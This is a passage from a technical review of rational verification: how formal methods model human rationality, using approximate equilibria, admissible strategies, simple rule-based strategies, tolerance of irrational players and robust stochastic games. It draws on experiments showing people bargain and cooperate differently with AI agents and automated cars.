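In most of these experiments, nobody lost anything when a participant took advantage of the machine. Outside the lab, someone could, because an automated car may have a passenger and a bargaining program is usually used on behalf of a company or a customer.

In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026), participants divided 100 points with either another person or an agent based on a GPT model. Bargaining lasted up to three alternating offers, with a penalty for delay. Participants offered more to people than to the agent, but were about equally willing to accept unfair offers from either.

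In another version, the agent's earnings could go to another participant. People then accepted its unfair offers more often, but their own offers did not become significantly more generous. Fu and colleagues suggest that the strong position of whoever makes the first offer may have left little room for generosity. Similarly, in the Trust game, participants still took advantage of the AI when Karpus and colleagues told them that it earned money for an institution. It is therefore unclear how much a visible passenger would change the way other drivers treat an automated car.

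### Which earlier results this changes

Results that depend on generosity are the least likely to carry over. Against a machine, people would probably pass less often at the end of a centipede game and cooperate less in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. A model in which people care only about their own payoffs should therefore be somewhat more accurate for play against machines than the earlier experiments suggest.

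Estimates of how many steps people reason also need to be measured again for play against machines, because they partly reflect beliefs about other people. What people believe about a machine depends on how its designers describe it. People who heard that an AI was being built to reason like a human expected it to act like one, while some who faced well-known chatbots expected equilibrium play. Even against the chatbots, 85% of the students did not choose 0, the equilibrium.

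The evidence that people miss their own best action still holds when the opponent is a machine. The mistakes in the two-person guessing game and the races to 100 did not come from kindness or doubt about the opponent, and the security experiments already used computed patrol schedules. People's noisy choices and dominated actions are therefore a problem for proofs about machines too.

The evidence for all of this is thin. Only 54 of the 90 studies in March's survey compared play with and without computer opponents, and most used computers programmed to follow a simple or equilibrium strategy. The guessing experiment with language models was small, and none of these experiments involved physical danger.

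These findings do suggest that designs that rely on people's goodwill are more exposed. The driver in the merging game brakes to protect herself, so the proof for that game does not depend on her goodwill towards the car. But a car waiting at a side road needs someone to choose to let it in, and an engineer who estimated its waiting time from how drivers treat each other would probably underestimate it.

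## Weaker rationality assumptions that verification can use

Formal methods offer several assumptions about people that fall between equilibrium and the worst case. Bulling, Jamroga and Dix (2008), in *Reasoning about Temporal Properties of Rational Play*, designed a logic that lets an engineer use any of them. The engineer specifies which combinations of strategies are plausible, and a model checker computes what the players can achieve if they use only those. In general, the check may need memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, but it takes polynomial time if only a few combinations are plausible.

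### Nobody could gain more than ε

In an approximate equilibrium, no player could gain more than a fixed amount ε by changing strategy alone. Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard (2023), in *Rational Verification for Nash and Subgame-Perfect Equilibria in Graph Games*, define a version for a machine with a fixed strategy. For every player i other than Leader and every alternative strategy σ′ᵢ,

μᵢ(σ₋ᵢ, σ′ᵢ) ≤ μᵢ(σ) + ε.

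With ε = 0, this is the Leader-fixed Nash equilibrium. The subgame-perfect version requires the same condition after every history.

In the four-move centipede game, ε must be at least $1.60 for approximate equilibrium to include every outcome that people reached. If both players pass at every move, the first gets $6.40 and cannot do better, but the second gets $1.60 and could have had $3.20 by taking at move 4. Games that end earlier need a smaller ε.

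| ε | Endings it allows | Games that ended some other way (of 281) |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | Move 1 | 261 |
| $0.20 | Moves 1 and 2 | 161 |
| $0.40 | Moves 1 to 3 | 57 |
| $0.80 | Moves 1 to 4 | 14 |
| $1.60 | All five | 0 |

When ε is $1.60, a specification about how the game ends has to hold for every ending, as in the worst case. The assumption still excludes some combinations of plans. If a machine plays second and always passes, a person who takes 40 cents at move 1 gives up $6. The assumption excludes this combination, although she may not have believed that the machine would pass. ε measures a player's losses against what the others actually do, so the assumption allows for small mistakes but not for a badly wrong belief.

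The required ε also grows with the stakes. Seven of the chess players in Levitt and colleagues' experiment gave up $64 at the last move, so ε would have to be $64 to cover them.

The table assumes that players don't randomise. If they do, ε limits their average loss, and a much smaller value fits the same data. First players earned $1.13 on average, while the best reply to the second players' choices would have earned $1.42. Second players earned $1.01 on average and could have earned $1.30. As a group, the students were within about 29 cents of equilibrium, even though their games ended in all five ways. Any ε above zero allows every ending with some small probability, because a player who rarely chooses a bad action loses little on average. With randomising players, approximate equilibrium can therefore support claims about how often an outcome occurs, but it can't rule one out.

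The merging game leaves more room for error. Failing to brake lowers the driver's payoff by 12, so if she doesn't randomise, the proof that merging is safe holds for any ε below 12. The proof covers mistakes that lose little, like the punishments that cost 2 cents in Goeree and Holt's experiment, but not a driver who fails to brake because she glances at her phone.

Allowing for ε need not make verification much harder. When players care about their long-run average reward, a computer can quickly check a proposed counterexample, whether the equilibrium is exact or allows a given ε, but no known method always finds one quickly. Other kinds of payoff can make verification difficult even with exact equilibrium. Brice and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide every case when each player has to keep a resource such as fuel from running out. When later rewards count for less than earlier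 ones, nobody knows whether such an algorithm exists.

### When no response is rational

Approximate equilibrium also fixes the flaw in rational verification that lets a machine pass when no rational response exists. Suppose Alice and Bob take turns, and either can end the game on their turn. If Alice ends it, both get 1, and if Bob ends it, both get 2. If neither ever ends it, Alice gets 0 and Bob gets 3. The machine makes no decisions and always gets 0.

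This game has no subgame-perfect equilibrium. If Alice planned to stop on two turns, Bob would stop just before the later one, to get 2 instead of 1. Alice would then do better by carrying on at the earlier turn, so in an equilibrium she can plan to stop on at most one turn. After that turn Alice would never stop, so Bob would never stop either, because carrying on gives him 3. But then Alice would do better by stopping.

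The machine therefore passes for any threshold, including payoffs it can never get. Brice calls this the temptation of chaos.

His repair finds the smallest ε for which an approximate equilibrium exists, then tests the machine against every response that is an equilibrium for that ε. In this game the smallest ε is 1. In one such equilibrium, both players plan to stop on every turn, and Alice could gain 1 by letting Bob stop first. The machine still gets 0, so it now fails for any threshold of 0 or more. The repaired check takes somewhat more computation because it has to find the smallest ε before testing the machine.

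Among the games Brice studied, a machine with a given strategy can pass in this way only under subgame-perfect equilibrium with long-run average rewards. The problem can arise in more cases if an algorithm designs the strategy and can use unlimited memory. Such a strategy could reward a person more for waiting longer, but not for waiting forever, so no waiting time is best and the person has no rational response.

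The repair doesn't bring the assumption any closer to how people behave, because it sets ε from the game alone, without using data about people. The centipede game has an exact equilibrium, so its smallest ε is 0, and the repaired check still uses exact equilibrium, in which the first player always takes at move 1.

### People who only avoid dominated strategies

A strategy is admissible if no other strategy weakly dominates it. In *Assume-Admissible Synthesis* (2015), Brenguier, Raskin and Sankur give each player a goal, such as never colliding or eventually reaching a lane. Their algorithms look for a strategy that achieves one player's goal as long as the others play admissible strategies, which doesn't require the others to predict anyone correctly.

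A game from Bulling and colleagues shows how this differs from equilibrium. One player proposes how to split two €1 coins, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If he rejects it, neither gets anything.

| Rationality assumption | Possible endings (proposer's coins first) |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 2–0, 1–1, 0–2 or no deal |
| Admissible strategies | 2–0, 1–1 or no deal |
| Subgame-perfect equilibrium | 2–0 or 1–1 |

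Nash equilibrium allows the proposer to give away both coins, because she may expect the responder to reject anything less. Admissibility rules this out, since offering one coin never pays her less and sometimes pays her more. Admissibility therefore doesn't always allow more behaviour than Nash equilibrium, even though it requires less knowledge of the other player. It does allow the responder to reject an offer of nothing, since he gets nothing either way, so a proof that the players always reach a deal works only under subgame-perfect equilibrium.

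In the centipede game, admissibility rules out only one of the five endings, the one in which nobody takes. This is because a second player who passes at move 2 always does at least as well by taking at move 4 as by passing again, and does better if the game gets that far. Play violated admissibility in only 14 of the 281 games (5%), compared with 261 for Nash equilibrium. Admissibility allows passing at the first three moves, whether people passed because they doubted their opponent, made a poor forecast or reasoned only a step or two ahead.

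It fails when people miss their own best action, as most players did in the two-person guessing game. It also fails when the model misrepresents their goals, as it would if the second player passed at move 4 out of generosity.

### Plans short enough to follow

Jamroga, Malvone and Murano (2017), in *Reasoning about Natural Strategic Ability*, argue that people are bad at carrying out complicated plans and unlikely to think of them in the first place. In most logics, a strategy can prescribe a different action for every possible history. In theirs, it can be a short list of rules, and the person follows the first one that applies. For someone using a ticket machine, the list might be:

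1. If you have no ticket and have selected nothing, select a ticket.
2. If you have no ticket and have selected one, pay.
3. Otherwise, do nothing.

The size of the strategy is the number of logical symbols in its conditions, which is 10 here. An engineer can then require that the customer be able to get a ticket with a strategy of size at most k, which rules out machines that require a larger one.

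This requirement concerns what people can do, so it suits a usability test better than a safety proof. To predict behaviour, an engineer also has to assume how people choose among simple strategies. A later paper, *Natural strategic ability*, considers Nash equilibria in these strategies and finds that the restriction significantly reduces the computation needed for rational verification.

If k is fixed, checking whether a simple strategy exists takes polynomial time, but the bound in Jamroga and colleagues' proof grows like p to the power of k², where p is the number of basic facts the rules can mention. With two facts and k = 10, that is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, although a good search could skip most of the possibilities.

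Some experimental results fit the assumption well. In Embrey and colleagues' repeated prisoner's dilemma, people mostly learned threshold strategies, which a short rule can describe. But a short strategy can still be hard to find. Many chess players missed the short winning rule in Race to 100, and most people in the two-person guessing game missed an even shorter rule, always choose 0.

The measure of size also depends on wording. Removing the second rule's condition about having selected a ticket reduces the size from 10 to 8 without changing what the customer does. The shorter version is probably no easier for a person to follow.

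### Tolerating a few people who do anything

When many people use a system, its designer can plan for some of them to behave irrationally. In 2006, Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern applied this idea to protocols for sharing a secret or computing a result jointly. A protocol tolerates t irrational players if nothing that any t players do can make the others worse off. They also required that no group of up to k players can gain by deviating together. With k = 1 and t = 0, the combined condition is Nash equilibrium. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern studied the limits of such protocols in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (2007).

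A protocol that tolerates even one or two mistakes can fail much less often. At the 2.6% error rate from Kneeland's ring games, ten independent choices include at least one mistake 23% of the time, two or more 2.6% of the time, and three or more 0.18% of the time. A protocol that tolerates two irrational players would fail about once in 540 uses, if those are the only mistakes people make.

This calculation depends heavily on people making mistakes independently, but a confusing software update may lead many people to make the same mistake at once. The players outside the tolerated group must also follow the equilibrium. In the number-guessing and centipede games, most people departed from it, so tolerating a small number t of deviating players would not be enough.

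The simplest way to check such a protocol is to consider every group of t people who might misbehave. There are 45 possible pairs among ten people, but about 75 million groups of five among 100. When there is only one person, as in the merging game, tolerating one irrational player is the same as the worst-case assumption.

### Uncertain probabilities, rational players

Robust verification allows for uncertainty about chance events, not for irrational people. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) studies games in which players move at the same time and chance affects what happens next. Engineers normally have to give an exact probability for each chance event, such as a car's wheels slipping when it brakes. The paper lets them give a range instead, say 1–3%, and looks for guarantees that hold for every value in it.

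If the players' interests are directly opposed, the method also assumes the worst about the opponent, so it needs no rationality assumption. Otherwise, it assumes that the players are in a Nash equilibrium that remains an equilibrium for every probability in the ranges. If there are several, it uses one with the highest total payoff in the worst case. This assumes more than rational verification does when it checks every equilibrium. In the merging game, the total is 5 when the car merges and the driver brakes, and 4 when the car waits and the driver holds her speed, so the method would never consider the equilibrium in which the car waits. There may also be no equilibrium that holds for every probability in the ranges, even if there is one for each exact set of probabilities.

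He and Parker built the method into PRISM-games, an existing model checker. In games where the players' interests are opposed, it performed about as well as verification with exact probabilities. Other games are harder because the method has to add an imaginary player who picks the probabilities that are worst for the players' total payoff.

An engineer could apply the same idea to human error by treating the person as a chance event instead of a player. Suppose drivers fail to brake between 0.1% and 10% of the time. The car then gets at least 3 − 13 × 0.1 = 1.7 on average from merging, compared with 1 from waiting. This approach can handle precision that varies between people and situations, if there is enough data to justify the range. It cannot show that collisions never happen, because He and Parker require every possible event to have a probability above zero.

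### Is safety against equilibrium play enough?

At the end of his thesis, Brice asks whether it is reasonable to call a system safe if it is safe only against responses that form an equilibrium. He notes that neither experiments nor proofs guarantee that people will reach an equilibrium when they have to guess what others will do. He wants such claims examined in each application, with data as well as theory. He also mentions research on concepts closer to how people behave, such as Herbert Simon's satisficing, in which people settle for an option that is good enough.

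Brice defends equilibrium using the economist Bernard Guerrien's distinction between describing what people do and prescribing what they should do. An equilibrium that describes people badly can still be a good protocol for them to follow. One example is a strong secure equilibrium, in which no group can harm another player without also harming one of its own members.

This defence works for software programmed to follow the protocol, although the model can then include the program directly instead of assuming that it is rational. The objection still applies to people, who may not follow a protocol just because someone gives it to them.

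The other defence of assuming equilibrium is that worst-case proofs can rule out useful systems, such as any self-driving car that drives on public roads. This is a good reason to assume something about how people behave, but the assumption can be weaker than equilibrium. In the merging game, it is enough to assume that the driver avoids weakly dominated plans.

Rational verification is most informative when a system fails. A system that causes a collision under an equilibrium response also fails the worst-case check, because people could respond that way. The engineer also learns why someone might do so, which a worst-case counterexample doesn't show. If the system passes, the engineer still has to find out how often real users depart from equilibrium and what happens when they do.
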